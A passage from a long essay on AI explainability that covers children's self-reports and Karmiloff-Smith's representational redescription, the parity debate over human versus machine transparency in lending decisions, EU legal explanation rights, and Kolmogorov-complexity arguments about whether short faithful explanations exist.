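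*Reading One's Own Mind* (Nichols and Stich, 2004) defends the older idea that we have special access to our own mental states. It distinguishes noticing a belief you have now from reasoning about one you had earlier, which is what the sweet-box question requires. For noticing, Nichols and Stich propose a simple mechanism that takes a belief, such as "there are pencils in the box", and turns it into "I believe that there are pencils in the box". On this view, damage could affect self-awareness and the understanding of other people separately, and they suggest this may happen in some cases of schizophrenia and autism. If both abilities relied on a single theory of mind, damage to it should impair both. The dispute continues over adults, where *How we know our own minds* (Carruthers, 2009) sides broadly with Gopnik and argues that we learn about our own attitudes by applying to ourselves the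 ability we use to read other minds.

This evidence supports the skeptic more strongly than the evidence from adults in one respect, because the children misreport what they thought, whereas Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they think, if not why. But children soon outgrow the mistake, which weakens the skeptic's case. The evidence also suggests that having the relevant information isn't always enough for an accurate self-report. The three-year-old may lack the concept of a false belief, and without that concept she can't describe the false belief she had.

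### Redescribing a skill

Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who trained in Piaget's laboratory in Geneva, developed a more hopeful account of the relation between skills and explanations. It began with a 1970s study, *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*, in which she and Inhelder asked children at a Geneva state school to balance blocks across a narrow metal bar. Some blocks balanced at their middle. Some were visibly heavier at one end, and others had metal hidden inside one end and so balanced off-centre for no visible reason.

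*Introduction* (Thomas and Johnson, 2018), the opening chapter of a collection of Karmiloff-Smith's papers, describes how the children's approach to balancing blocks changed with age. Four- and five-year-olds slid a block back and forth over the bar, letting go and catching it, until they felt it balance. Six- and seven-year-olds believed that things balance at their middle, so they kept starting there, and they made more errors than the younger children. Eight- and nine-year-olds stopped to think first, and some explained that you have to be careful because a block can be heavier on one side.

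The six-year-olds did worse because they had learned a theory that things balance at their middle. Many things do, so the theory is an advance on treating each block as a new problem, but it led the children to neglect what they could feel with their hands. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder noticed that a theory also changes what counts as a failure. A child who just wants the block to stay up is happy when it balances off-centre, but a child with the middle theory sees a contradiction, because by that theory the block should have fallen.

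The study is small, and informal by current standards. The paper reports a sample of 67 children aged four and a half to nine and a half, but this appears to count 23 of them twice, because 44 took part at first and 23 of those came back about a year later. The researchers didn't fix the order of the blocks in advance, and they made up new problems during the session to test their guesses about a child's theory. They also warn against reading the ages as fixed stages. The 22 children who also built toy railway circuits showed that a child could be testing a theory in one task and simply trying to succeed in the other.

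Later work by Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues supports the main observation. *Children balance theories and evidence in exploration, explanation, and learning* (2012) compared children who thought that blocks balance at their middle (average age 6 years 10 months) with children who took weight into account (7 years 5 months). Both groups explored a block more when it balanced in a way their own theory ruled out. If they found a magnet that could be holding the block up, they used it to explain away the result. The children's theories therefore affected what they investigated as well as what they said.

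A dip in performance doesn't by itself show that a learner is forming a theory. Karmiloff-Smith compared the dip with the way English-speaking children learn past tenses. They say "thought" correctly at first, then sometimes "thinked", and finally "thought" again. She took this as a sign that the child had found a general rule and was applying it too widely. But Plunkett and Marchman (1991), in *U-shaped learning and frequency effects in a multilayered perceptron*, trained a simple neural network on past tenses, and it too went through periods of getting verbs wrong that it had previously got right. The network only adjusted its connections and had no explicit rule. The case that the block-balancing children were forming a theory depends more on their persistence in trying to balance blocks at the middle and on what the older children could say.

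### Four levels of knowledge

Karmiloff-Smith concluded that children keep learning a task after they have mastered it. In a process she called *representational redescription*, they recode the knowledge inside a working routine into forms that other parts of the mind can use. She thought this process starts from success, whereas Piaget had thought that conflict and contradiction drive development. She also thought it happens separately in each area of knowledge.

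Her 1986 study of French-speaking children illustrates the levels. She put the children in situations where they had to choose between words like "a", "the" and "my", then asked why they had chosen the word they did.

| Level | What the child can do with the knowledge | Example from the study of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Use it as a fixed routine | Picks the right article, from about age four or five |
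| Primary explicit | Compare and adjust parts of it, without awareness | Starts to say the wrong article, then stops and corrects it |
| Secondary explicit | Be aware of it, but not put it into words | No separate test |
| Tertiary explicit | Put it into words | Explains, at about eight, that it was "the book" because there was only one |

*Representational Redescription* (McClelland, 2021) recounts another of Karmiloff-Smith's examples. French uses *un* for both "a" and "one". Some children who had been using it correctly began to say *un de mouchoir* when they meant "one handkerchief" and *un mouchoir* when they meant "a handkerchief". No adult speaks like this, so the children can't have been copying. They seem to have noticed that *un* had two meanings. Later they dropped the *de* and sounded just as they had at the start, but on her account they were now using a different kind of knowledge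 to produce the same words.

She also looked for the intermediate levels in drawing. When she asked children to draw a person, house or animal "that does not exist", four- to six-year-olds changed the size or shape of the parts but drew them in their usual order. Eight- to ten-year-olds moved parts around and mixed categories, for example by giving a person an animal's legs. To check whether the younger children were simply less inventive, she asked eight more of them to draw a man with two heads. Seven slowly drew two complete bodies, one for each head. They had a routine for drawing a man and apparently couldn't take out only the part they needed. Eight children is a very small sample, but a lack of imagination is unlikely to explain the result, since the experimenter had given them the idea.

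The theory has had critics from the beginning. *Beyond representational redescription* objects that several of its basic terms, including "implicit information" and "behavioural success", elude definition. Without a definition of behavioural success, we can't say when a child has mastered a task, so we can't test the theory's claim that redescription follows mastery.

In *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, Abrahamsen (1993) offers an explanation of the drawings that doesn't involve redescription. Her imaginary child, Paloma, has always had separate concepts of a head, an arm and a leg. As she practises, drawing a person becomes a single automatic routine, and she loses the ability to match its steps to these concepts. Later she learns to coordinate the two again, and can then leave out a leg or swap it with an arm. Paloma's knowledge stays the same throughout, but she gets better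 at using it. Carassa and Tirassa similarly argue that Karmiloff-Smith's model concerns how people use knowledge, not how they represent it. Abrahamsen points out that a general ability like Paloma's should improve many skills at around the same time. In several areas that Karmiloff-Smith studied, children were at the implicit level at three or four, the next level at five and the verbal level at six or seven, which fits Abrahamsen's idea better than the idea that each area has its own timetable. The mismatch between blocks and toy railways fits Karmiloff-Smith's view better.

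In 1998, Karmiloff-Smith asked a postdoctoral researcher, Michael Thomas, to build a computer model of redescription. Thomas and Brady (2020), in *Quo vadis modularity in the 2020s?*, recall that he got stuck before he could start because he couldn't decide between two possible mechanisms. In the first, a system that has mastered a skill goes on to reorganise its own knowledge, though it was unclear what would drive this. In the second, the skill stays much as it is, while dormant connections to other systems, such as those for speech and deliberate control, grow stronger. The project lapsed. Thomas and Brady say that no competing theory has since emerged to explain how children develop explicit knowledge. This seems a little strong given Abrahamsen's proposal, although hers was only a sketch.

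### Gestures and explaining aloud

Children sometimes show with their hands what they leave out of their explanations. In *The mismatch between gesture and speech as an index of transitional knowledge* (1986), Breckinridge Church and Susan Goldin-Meadow asked children between about five and eight questions such as whether the amount of water changes when someone pours it from a tall glass into a wide dish. A child might say that the dish has less water because the water is lower, while her hands show how wide the dish is. She needs the width to understand why the amount is the same, but she never mentions it. After some training, children whose gestures often differed from their words improved more than those whose gestures matched.

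So an attentive observer can sometimes see that a child has grasped something before she can say it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain a learner from outside. But the observer can't tell from the gesture what caused the child's answer. The child still says that the amount has changed, so she has probably noticed the width without using it.

Explaining can also change what a learner knows. Michelene Chi and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting self-explanations improves understanding*, asked 14 eighth graders to explain each line of a text on blood circulation as they read it, while 10 others read the text twice. The students who explained learned more, which researchers call the *self-explanation effect*. Kiran Bisra and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Self-Explanation*, combined 69 comparisons and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow a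 bell curve, the average student who explained did better than about 71% of those who didn't.

In *Selective effects of explanation on learning during early childhood* (2014), Cristine Legare and Tania Lombrozo found that explaining can both help and hinder learning in children aged three to six. They showed the children a mechanical toy and prompted some of them to explain it. The children who explained understood better how the parts made the toy work, and in a second study those who offered explanations were also better at building a new toy that worked the same way. But they were no better at remembering details irrelevant to how the toy worked, such as the colours of its parts, and the younger ones could be worse. Explaining seems to direct children's attention towards causes and away from other details.

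Despite its name, the self-explanation effect is weak evidence about whether self-reports are accurate. Chi's students explained blood circulation to themselves and Legare and Lombrozo's children explained a toy, so neither group had to know anything about its own mental processes. The effect could still make self-reports accurate indirectly. A child who works out a rule by explaining something may start to follow it, and if someone later asks how she did the task, she can correctly state the rule. Her explanation would then be faithful because it had changed how she did the task, although it might have been false the first time she gave it.

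### What the networks of 1993 lacked

In 1993 Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark applied her theory to neural networks in *The Cognizer's Innards*. A network of that period learned a task by adjusting its connections until its answers were right. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought this was quite a good model of how children first master a task, but that a network stops at the point where a child starts redescribing what it has learned. A network's knowledge of the different aspects of a task is too interwoven for it to work on any of them separately. Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, quotes their summary that this is "knowledge *in* the system" but not yet "knowledge *to* the system".

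Karmiloff-Smith had already made the point in person to James McClelland, a leading builder of such networks, after he presented one at a conference in Oxford in 1987. His network learned to judge which side of a balance would go down. Like children's, its judgments depended at first only on the number of weights, and later also on their distance from the centre. She told him that he had covered the implicit part of the problem but missed the redescription, which she thought was more important. McClelland now agrees that standard networks don't explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge.

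Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested that a learner might keep its original network for doing the task and remove the least important units from a copy. The smaller copy would be easier to examine and reuse. Abrahamsen liked the idea but doubted that it would be enough. A simple network merges the steps of a procedure. Removing some of its units wouldn't necessarily separate those steps again, and it wouldn't label the parts that remain.

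McClelland describes later work with Andrew Lampinen that gets closer. In their system, a pattern of activity in one network sets the connections of another, which then plays a game. Because the pattern stands for everything the second network can do, a third network can learn to transform it, for example by turning a strategy for winning into one for losing. After practising on some games, the system can transform strategies for others. It can therefore operate on its own knowledge, much as Karmiloff-Smith wanted. But Lampinen designed the arrangement and chose the transformations. In a child the process is supposed to start by itself, and McClelland wrote in 2021 that no existing network design had captured that.

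Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that people can learn language because they can already redescribe what they know. Dennett suggested the reverse, that redescription might depend on learning a language. In his example, a toddler whose mother says "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" starts repeating the words near the stove, and elsewhere, with little idea of what they mean. In this way she gets into the habit of commenting on what she does. She can store the words, compare them and think about them later, and eventually she can use them as concepts. Dennett called these ideas "speculations" and offered no experiment to support them. If he is right, networks that learn language might have an ingredient of redescription that the networks of 1993 lacked. Researchers can now test whether such networks have internal representations that they can put into words.

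### From children to machines

Most of the skeptic's evidence from this research shows that children become able to explain a skill after they acquire it, sometimes years later and sometimes only a few arithmetic problems later. Such a delay is weak evidence that a skill can't be explained. In the ball and shortcut experiments, the researchers could explain what caused the child's behaviour before the child could, which is direct evidence against the premise that skills like these resist explanation in any system that has them.

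However, people never learn to describe some of their skills. Most cyclists start a right turn by steering briefly left, and few know they do this, even after years of riding. Native speakers follow many grammar rules that they could never state. A machine that developed exactly as a child does would therefore probably have some skills it couldn't describe, though researchers could still study them from outside, as they could study the skier's.

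A machine also probably won't develop as a child does. Karmiloff-Smith thought that success sets off redescription, but training changes a network mainly in response to its errors, so it should change a network little once the answers are right. There are partial exceptions. In *Grokking* (2022), Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. The networks soon got all the training examples right, but they could fill in the missing entries only after much more training. They had reorganised what they had learned after training seemed complete. But at the earlier point they had mastered only the examples, not the task, and the reorganisation gave them no way to report what they had learned.

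Language models also learn skills and explanations in a different order from children. A child can usually do something before she can describe it, and she learns the words while other people watch what she does and ask her about it. If she can explain a skill clearly after years of practice, that is some evidence that she has gained new insight into it. A language model's fluent explanation isn't evidence of the same kind, because the model learns from an enormous amount of text in which people explain how *they* do things, and it could have learned the explanation separately from the skill. For example, it can give the textbook method for adding two long numbers whether or not it adds that way itself.

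Training a model to explain itself could help, as explaining helps children, but it could also fail in the same way as Norvig's explaining system, by teaching the model only to give plausible explanations. Siegler and Stern could tell true reports from false ones because they had the solution times, which didn't depend on what the child said. Researchers need a similarly independent measure of what a model is doing for each skill, since the children in Geneva could be testing theories about blocks while still just trying to get the toy trains to work.

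## Whether machines should be held to the human standard

A machine with human-level generality might be explainable enough even if it is no more explainable than a person. We already let people decide who gets a loan, a job or bail, although they can't always say what influenced them. Some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to demand more of machines. According to this *parity argument*, it might not matter if the skeptic is right about how explainable such machines will be.

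### The case for parity

The best-known version of this argument is in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019). The paper responds in part to a 2018 report in which a House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. The paper replies that human decision-makers can't meet that standard either. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's impression of which witness was credible. A judge's written reasons can also hide the real ones, because a judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents for support.

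Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry about this.

Zerilli and colleagues still want a legal right to an explanation, but they think it should be the kind of explanation people give each other. They rely on Dennett's *intentional stance*, from which we explain behaviour by beliefs and desires and ignore the mechanism. For example, Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a home. Her friends would learn nothing useful from a description of her neurons. For a machine, the equivalent might be a short list of how much each factor counted, or a statement of what would have changed the result. A car insurer could tell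 a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

That last example holds the machine to a higher standard than we hold a judge. The explanation is causal, and anyone with access to the insurer's system can test it by rerunning her case. We can't test a judge's explanation this way. So the explanations that Zerilli and colleagues recommend could already be better than the ones people get from human decision-makers, as long as someone checks them.

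Many people seem to apply a double standard. Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), who covered the research for the British Psychological Society, the team thinks this is because we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide. That would be a bad reason for treating machines more strictly, but there could be good ones.

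### Are people and machines equally opaque?

Whether machines are at least as transparent as people depends on which decisions we compare. People miss some influences on their judgements, but the renters Morris and colleagues studied reported fairly accurately how much each feature of a home had mattered to them. It also depends on whether "transparent" means what decision-makers can tell us about themselves or what others can find out about them. Machines have a large advantage in the second sense, because researchers can record and alter everything inside them.

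Thomson, van Stein and colleagues (2023), in *The Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI*, overlook this advantage. They doubt that science will explain individual human decisions within any reasonable time, and ask what justification we then have for trying to explain artificial intelligence. But they also say that we know much less about how brain activity develops than about how artificial networks do. That seems a good reason to work on the networks, where researchers are more likely to succeed. Thomson and colleagues would rather we relied on gut feelings to decide what role AI should have. Gut feelings can work well in familiar situations, but AI is a new and unfamiliar kind of decision-maker.

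In the 2026 essay *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, the psychologist Nick Chater makes the more radical claim that the mind contains no stable beliefs and desires for us to observe, so we make up reasons as fast as others ask for them. His evidence includes choice blindness, in which people may justify a choice they didn't make, for example by praising the earrings on a face they didn't choose. The essay's opening summary adds that "our demand for perfectly transparent AI is deeply misguided".

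The reasoning behind that addition is presumably that minds store no reasons, that intelligent machines won't either, and that it makes no sense to demand a report of something that doesn't exist. The claim about minds is too strong. The renters had preferences stable enough for a model to estimate, and they reported them better than their observers did. The comparison with machines is also doubtful. A network may store no belief that an applicant is a bad risk, but it does store weights, and something in its calculation produced the refusal. We can look for that cause whether or not it resembles a belief. Chater may be right that nobody should expect *perfect* transparency, but an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her isn't asking for that.

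### Reasons for a double standard

Even if people and machines were equally opaque, we might still have reason to demand more of machines. Philosophers who defend a double standard argue roughly as follows:

1. We should make important decisions as transparent as we can at a reasonable cost.
2. We can often examine and redesign a machine's workings, but we can rarely do this with a brain.
3. So we should often demand more transparency from machines than from people.

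The first premise is hard to reject, though people can disagree about how much it is reasonable to give up for transparency. For example, a hospital would harm patients if it replaced an accurate opaque system with a simpler, more transparent one that missed more tumours.

Defenders of the double standard support the second premise with the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, in which 189 people died. A faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and the flight-control software pushed it down. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high. This is true in a way, but engineers who want to prevent another crash need to know that the software relied on a single sensor. Explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are therefore not always enough.

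However, Boeing's software was not a learned system. Engineers had specified what it should do, so they could trace the fault to someone's decision. With a neural network, access to the workings is an advantage only if researchers can understand what they find.

A better reason for the double standard is that organisations have more control over their machines than over their staff. A bank chooses its system, the training data and the decisions it will use the system for, and can withdraw the system at any time, but it can't choose what its loan officers absorbed as children. The bank is therefore more responsible for the system's faults than for its officers' faults, and has more reason to look for them.

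Scale matters too. Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that a single algorithm can make decisions about millions of people, and reply that a supreme court does as well. They think the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who or what decides. But when many people make similar decisions, they make different mistakes, so if one loan officer unfairly refuses an applicant, she can try another bank. If all the banks use the same system, they will all unfairly refuse her.

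Zerilli and colleagues also allow an exception: a double standard would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because regulation should then bring out the best that machines can do. They didn't think this applied to explanations, since as far as they knew nobody had argued that machines could be more transparent than people. Defenders of the double standard now make that argument, and if they are right, the exception covers explanations as well.

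### What institutions add

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure (2021) rejects the parity argument on political grounds. Maclure starts from John Rawls's idea of *public reason*, according to which people who exercise power over citizens owe them reasons those citizens could reasonably accept. Maclure concludes that an organisation that automates decisions about people's rights and opportunities should have a legal duty to explain and justify those decisions. Maclure denies that the limits of human thinking remove this duty.

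One reason to agree is that organisations don't have to rely on one person's introspection. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* gives the example of a solicitor, whose clients often follow advice without a full account of what led to it. But the solicitor works within a system of professional accountability and must be prepared to justify the advice if asked.

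Zerilli and colleagues doubt that such demands improve the reasons much. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why they should go first. That is weak evidence about courts, where the other side has lawyers looking for bad reasons. A more serious problem is that the solicitor's justification may be sound without being the real cause of the advice. Institutions can often work around this. If a bank reviews a refusal from the beginning, a new officer can correct the decision without discovering what influenced the first one. But the same remedy is available when a machine made the first decision, so the argument supports a right to a justification and a review more than a right to know how the machine works.

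Da Silva takes this further in a reply to Maclure, arguing that public reason doesn't require medical AI to be explainable in any strong sense, because public bodies can test whether it is accurate and safe. This is persuasive where doctors later find out who had the disease, but less so for loans. The bank finds out whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have, so it can't easily count its mistaken refusals.

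### Explaining a decision from outside

People explained one another for thousands of years without knowing any neuroscience, so perhaps they can explain a machine without understanding its insides. Cappelen and Dever (2021) develop this thought in *Making AI Intelligible* with a story about a woman called Lucie. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550 out of 1,000, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections and lets her watch the calculation. She points to one unit's output, 13,483, and asks what it means. The bank says it doesn't mean anything by itself.

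Cappelen and Dever are *externalists* about meaning. They think that what a system's states represent depends on the system's relations to the outside world. SmartCredit learned by imitating the scores that human assessors gave in millions of old cases. On Cappelen and Dever's view, this history helps make Lucie's score of 550 a claim about her creditworthiness. With different training, the same network might have rated her taste in films.

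If internal structure were unnecessary for explanation, the skeptic's argument from size would be much weaker. A network with a trillion weights could be as easy to explain as a small one, provided that people knew its history and purpose. But this kind of explanation answers only some of Lucie's questions. She can learn from the history of SmartCredit's training why the number is a credit score, but not why hers is 550, or whether her low income, her late card payments or the French film fans she follows on Twitter lowered it.

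The bank could also answer that question from outside, by changing one entry at a time. But two networks can agree on every case tested and still differ on an untested one. When it matters what a system will do in new situations, evidence about internal workings could help to tell such networks apart.

Explaining people from outside also works partly because we already know so much about them. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* makes this point against the parity argument. We know the social norms that shape people's decisions, and an explanation we find ourselves can be as good as one the decision-maker gives us. For example, someone who knows the local prejudices may suspect why a bank's staff refuse applicants from one district, even if none of the staff would say so. This knowledge helps with a machine that has copied human prejudices, but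 much less with one that uses a pattern no person had noticed, as the retina networks did.

In *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence*, Świechowski (2022) nearly reverses the parity argument. He holds that anything with general intelligence should be able to justify its decisions much as people do, and he cites neural networks' failure to do so as one reason to think they were far from general intelligence. He allows an exception for intuition but thinks people rarely need it. The evidence on adults makes that doubtful.

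Language models can now produce a sensible justification for almost any decision, so one version of this test has since become easy to pass. Świechowski also asks for a deep explanation of the thought process, which is much harder to give, and many people would fail that version. A system could therefore be generally intelligent and good at justifying its decisions even if neither it nor any person could accurately explain how it reached them.

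### What a refused applicant can do with each answer

Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of failing to repay is above 10%. Its system puts one applicant at 12%, and the bank tells her that her debts are too high, at 45% of her income. These invented figures show what happens when someone changes her application and runs it again:

| Change to the application | Estimated risk | Result |
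|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | Refused |
| Debts fall to 30% of income | 11% | Refused |
| Address in another district | 8% | Approved |

The bank's statement about her debts may be a good *justification*, since people with large debts often fail to repay. It lets her judge whether the refusal was reasonable and challenge it if the bank counted a loan she has already paid off. But if she assumes her debts caused the refusal, she may spend two years paying them off and be refused again.

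The *causal explanation* is that her address made the difference. She probably won't move house to get a loan, but she now knows that paying off debts wouldn't have been enough, and she may have grounds for a complaint of discrimination.

Philosophers distinguish the *motivating* reason that moved someone to act from a *normative* reason that justifies the action. In *Justifiability and AI*, Savulescu, Babic and Cohen argue that programs that construct an explanation of an opaque system's decision afterwards are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative ones at most. An applicant would then get a justification that looks like a causal explanation, which is worse than a justification labelled as one.

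A human loan officer can also mislead an applicant about why he refused her. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) imagines three shoppers who choose among identical stockings and all say they picked the brightest pair. Sylvia did choose hers because she thought they were brightest, so she is wrong about the stockings but right about her reason. Roberto and Swati were both influenced by the stockings' position, but Roberto confabulates, while Swati thinks she is being asked to justify her choice. A loan officer might likewise say he refused an applicant because she had missed payments. If he believed that because he misread her file, correcting his mistake should change his mind, but if he refused her because he disliked her accent, the correction may not change his decision.

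The bank could also give the applicant a *commitment*, a promise to lend to her once her debts fall to 30% of her income, provided that nothing else gets worse. Even if her debts weren't the reason for the first decision, the promise would make them the basis for the next one. She could plan around it and complain if the bank broke it.

Some philosophers think people's ordinary explanations work partly by shaping what they do later, which they call *mindshaping*. When an officer says he refused an applicant because of her debts, he puts himself under pressure to treat the next applicant with similar debts the same way, because his colleagues will call him inconsistent if he doesn't. His explanation may then predict his future decisions even if it was wrong about the past one. These philosophers conclude that people can sometimes be more transparent than machines, because a program's explanation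 of a machine's decision puts no such pressure on the machine.

Some experimental evidence suggests that stated reasons affect people in this way. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a policy statement, then misled some of them into thinking they had supported the opposite view. Many didn't notice and defended the view they hadn't expressed. Their attitudes were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons. But changing an opinion on one policy is easier than controlling a bias across hundreds of loan applications. An officer could sincerely commit to judging applicants by their debts and still be stricter with those whose accents he dislikes.

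Machines differ from people in this respect, but only to a limited extent. A separate explaining program doesn't change the system it explains. A reason that a language model gives for its own decision may affect what it writes later in the same conversation, but usually won't affect the next applicant's case. The bank can still make the commitment itself. It can add a rule that overrides the system or retrain the system, and then test whether the system complies. Such a commitment could even be more reliable than an officer's, because the bank can test it on thousands of invented applications.

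### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, but a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing rights.

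The word "actually" rules out a justification invented afterwards. The law therefore requires a faithful causal explanation, but only of the applicant's own case and in terms she can follow. The table above would be a good start.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends to decisions that people make with the help of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 covers only those systems, an applicant who is refused credit may not be able to rely on it before then. In the meantime, she can use the data protection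 rule if the automated score effectively decided her case.

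## Whether a short enough explanation exists

European law assumes that a bank can explain its system's decision in terms an applicant can follow. Skeptics question this because of the size of such systems. If a system has learned enough detail, any explanation short enough for a person to follow may leave out too much to be faithful.

### The compression argument

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) describes a network that decides on a loan from 100 facts about the applicant. The bank could show her all 100 facts and all the weights, but that would be a copy of the network, and she would learn little from it. It could instead cite the one or two facts that counted most, but the others also contributed, and without them the decision might have been different. Yampolskiy concludes that for some decisions no explanation is both completely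 accurate and comprehensible.

*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) argues that explanations will have to leave out more as networks grow, if the amount of information people can take in stays roughly the same. Early research on explanations found that too much information overwhelms people, though pictures can raise that limit a little. If a person can take in the equivalent of 1,000 numbers, that is a thousandth of a network with a million weights, but only a billionth of one with a trillion.

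This comparison works only if the number of weights measures how much there is to explain, and often it doesn't. We could describe a trillion weights in one sentence if they were all 0.5. Sarkar also mentions the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, that large networks do well partly because they are more likely to contain a small network that could match them if trained alone. So the compression argument has to be about how far we can shorten a description of the network rather than how big the network is.

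Yampolskiy argues for this further claim by treating explanation as lossless compression, which shortens something without losing information, and pointing out that no method can shorten everything. For example, there are 1,024 sequences of ten bits (zeros and ones) but only 1,023 shorter sequences, counting the empty one. A method that shortened all 1,024 would have to give two of them the same short version, and nobody could tell which one it stood for. This proves that some sequences can't be compressed, but not that trained networks are among them.

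### The shortest program

The standard measure of how far something can be compressed is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million digits that repeat "01" have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because the program would have to contain nearly all the results. The choice of programming language changes the measure by no more than a fixed amount. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. If someone finds a short program, we know the complexity is low, but it may be low even if nobody has found one.

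Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to state the compression argument formally, on three assumptions:

- An AI system is a function, meaning a rule that gives an output for each input.
- An explanation is another function that approximates the system and that people can interpret.
- People can interpret a function only if its Kolmogorov complexity is below some limit.

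The main theorem is that any explanation significantly simpler than the system must give a different output for at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function and have the same shortest program, so neither could be simpler.

The theorem is correct but a much weaker obstacle than it sounds. It compares the explanation with the shortest program that behaves like the system, not with the system's weights, so an enormous network could still have a short and perfect explanation. It also guarantees only that a shorter explanation will be wrong on at least one input, which might be one that nobody ever uses. Rao also argues that no regulation can achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error all at once, because the error becomes significant as the gap in complexity between the system and its explanation grows.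 But the formula cited for this doesn't include the size of the gap.

In one respect the theorem is too favorable to the optimistic view, because any program with the same outputs as the network qualifies as a perfect explanation, even if it works in a completely different way. A causal explanation has to describe how the network itself produces its outputs, and that description could be much longer.

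### Twenty yes-or-no facts

Suppose a bank's system looks at 20 yes-or-no facts about an applicant and answers yes or no. A complete table of its behaviour has one row for each possible combination of facts, which makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. Each row can contain either answer, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible tables, each a different function.

There are fewer than 2^10,001 explanations of up to 10,000 bits, which is about 200 words of ordinary text, so they can describe at most one function in 2^1,038,575. Even explanations of up to a million bits, nearly the length of the table itself, could describe fewer than one function in 2^48,000.

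Allowing some mistakes doesn't help either. Rao's proof shows that for nearly every function of this kind, any explanation up to about 18% of the table's length gets at least a quarter of the rows wrong. That limit is roughly 189,000 bits here, far more than the 10,000 we allowed. Rao claims the same for explanations almost as long as the table, which can't be right, because an explanation that lists 60% of the rows and guesses "no" for the others would get about 80% right.

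Nearly all functions of 20 bits have no short explanation, even an approximate one, but some have a very short one. *Parity*, for example, answers yes when an odd number of the 20 bits are 1. That sentence describes every row of its truth table, which has as many rows as the table of any other 20-bit function.

Parity is also a problem for Yampolskiy's loan example, where the bank must cite either all the facts or the top two. Under a parity rule with 20 facts, every fact matters equally and changing any one reverses the answer, so citing only two would be worthless. The full explanation is still short, because the answer depends only on whether the number of true facts is odd or even.

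The compression argument therefore depends on whether learned functions are more like parity or a random table, and there is good reason to think they have some structure. If the bank's table were random, a system that had learned 10,000 rows could only guess at the rest and would get about half of them right. A system that does much better on new applicants must have picked up a pattern. Engineers keep only systems that do well on new cases, so the functions they use are very unusual among all possible functions.

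Having structure doesn't guarantee a short explanation. A description could be a thousandth of the length of the full table and still fill a library. Rao argues that explanations get exponentially longer as the number of inputs grows, even for smooth functions, whose output changes only gradually. Rao divides the possible inputs into a grid and lists an output for each cell. With ten steps per input, two inputs need 100 cells and 20 inputs need 10²⁰. But this is the length of only one possible explanation, and a shorter one may exist. The average of 20 numbers, for example, is a smooth function that can be explained in a few words. Rao also acknowledges that real data often vary in far fewer ways than the number of inputs suggests, which makes the grid far smaller.

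### Short answers to particular questions

An explanation that leaves out most of the system can still answer a particular question exactly. Sarkar gives the example of an employee who was late because her bus was cancelled and she had to walk. Her lateness had many other causes, including where she lives and how fast she walks, but her manager wants to know why she was late today when she usually isn't.

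The same goes for the applicant with an estimated risk of 12%. The bank would have approved them at another address, and that is true whether its system has a hundred weights or a trillion. Yampolskiy is right that many other facts contributed to the estimate, but they don't make this answer less accurate.

Rao proves that explanations can be much shorter if they only have to cover cases close to a given one. For very close cases, this is trivial. If a system's output changes gradually, nearly identical applicants get nearly the same estimate, so "about 12%" accurately describes the system's behaviour for all of them. This tells an applicant nothing beyond her own result. To learn something useful, she needs to know about a change big enough to make a difference to that result.

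Sometimes no single change would reverse a system's decision. Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least 50 of 100 facts in their favour, and an applicant has 40. She would need to change ten of the other 60, and there are about 75 billion ways to choose them. We can still explain her refusal in one sentence, because every fact counts equally. But if the facts affected one another in thousands of irregular ways, the bank could tell her a few changes that would have worked, but it might have no short explanation of why it refused her.

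### Would a fully explained language model be an expert system?

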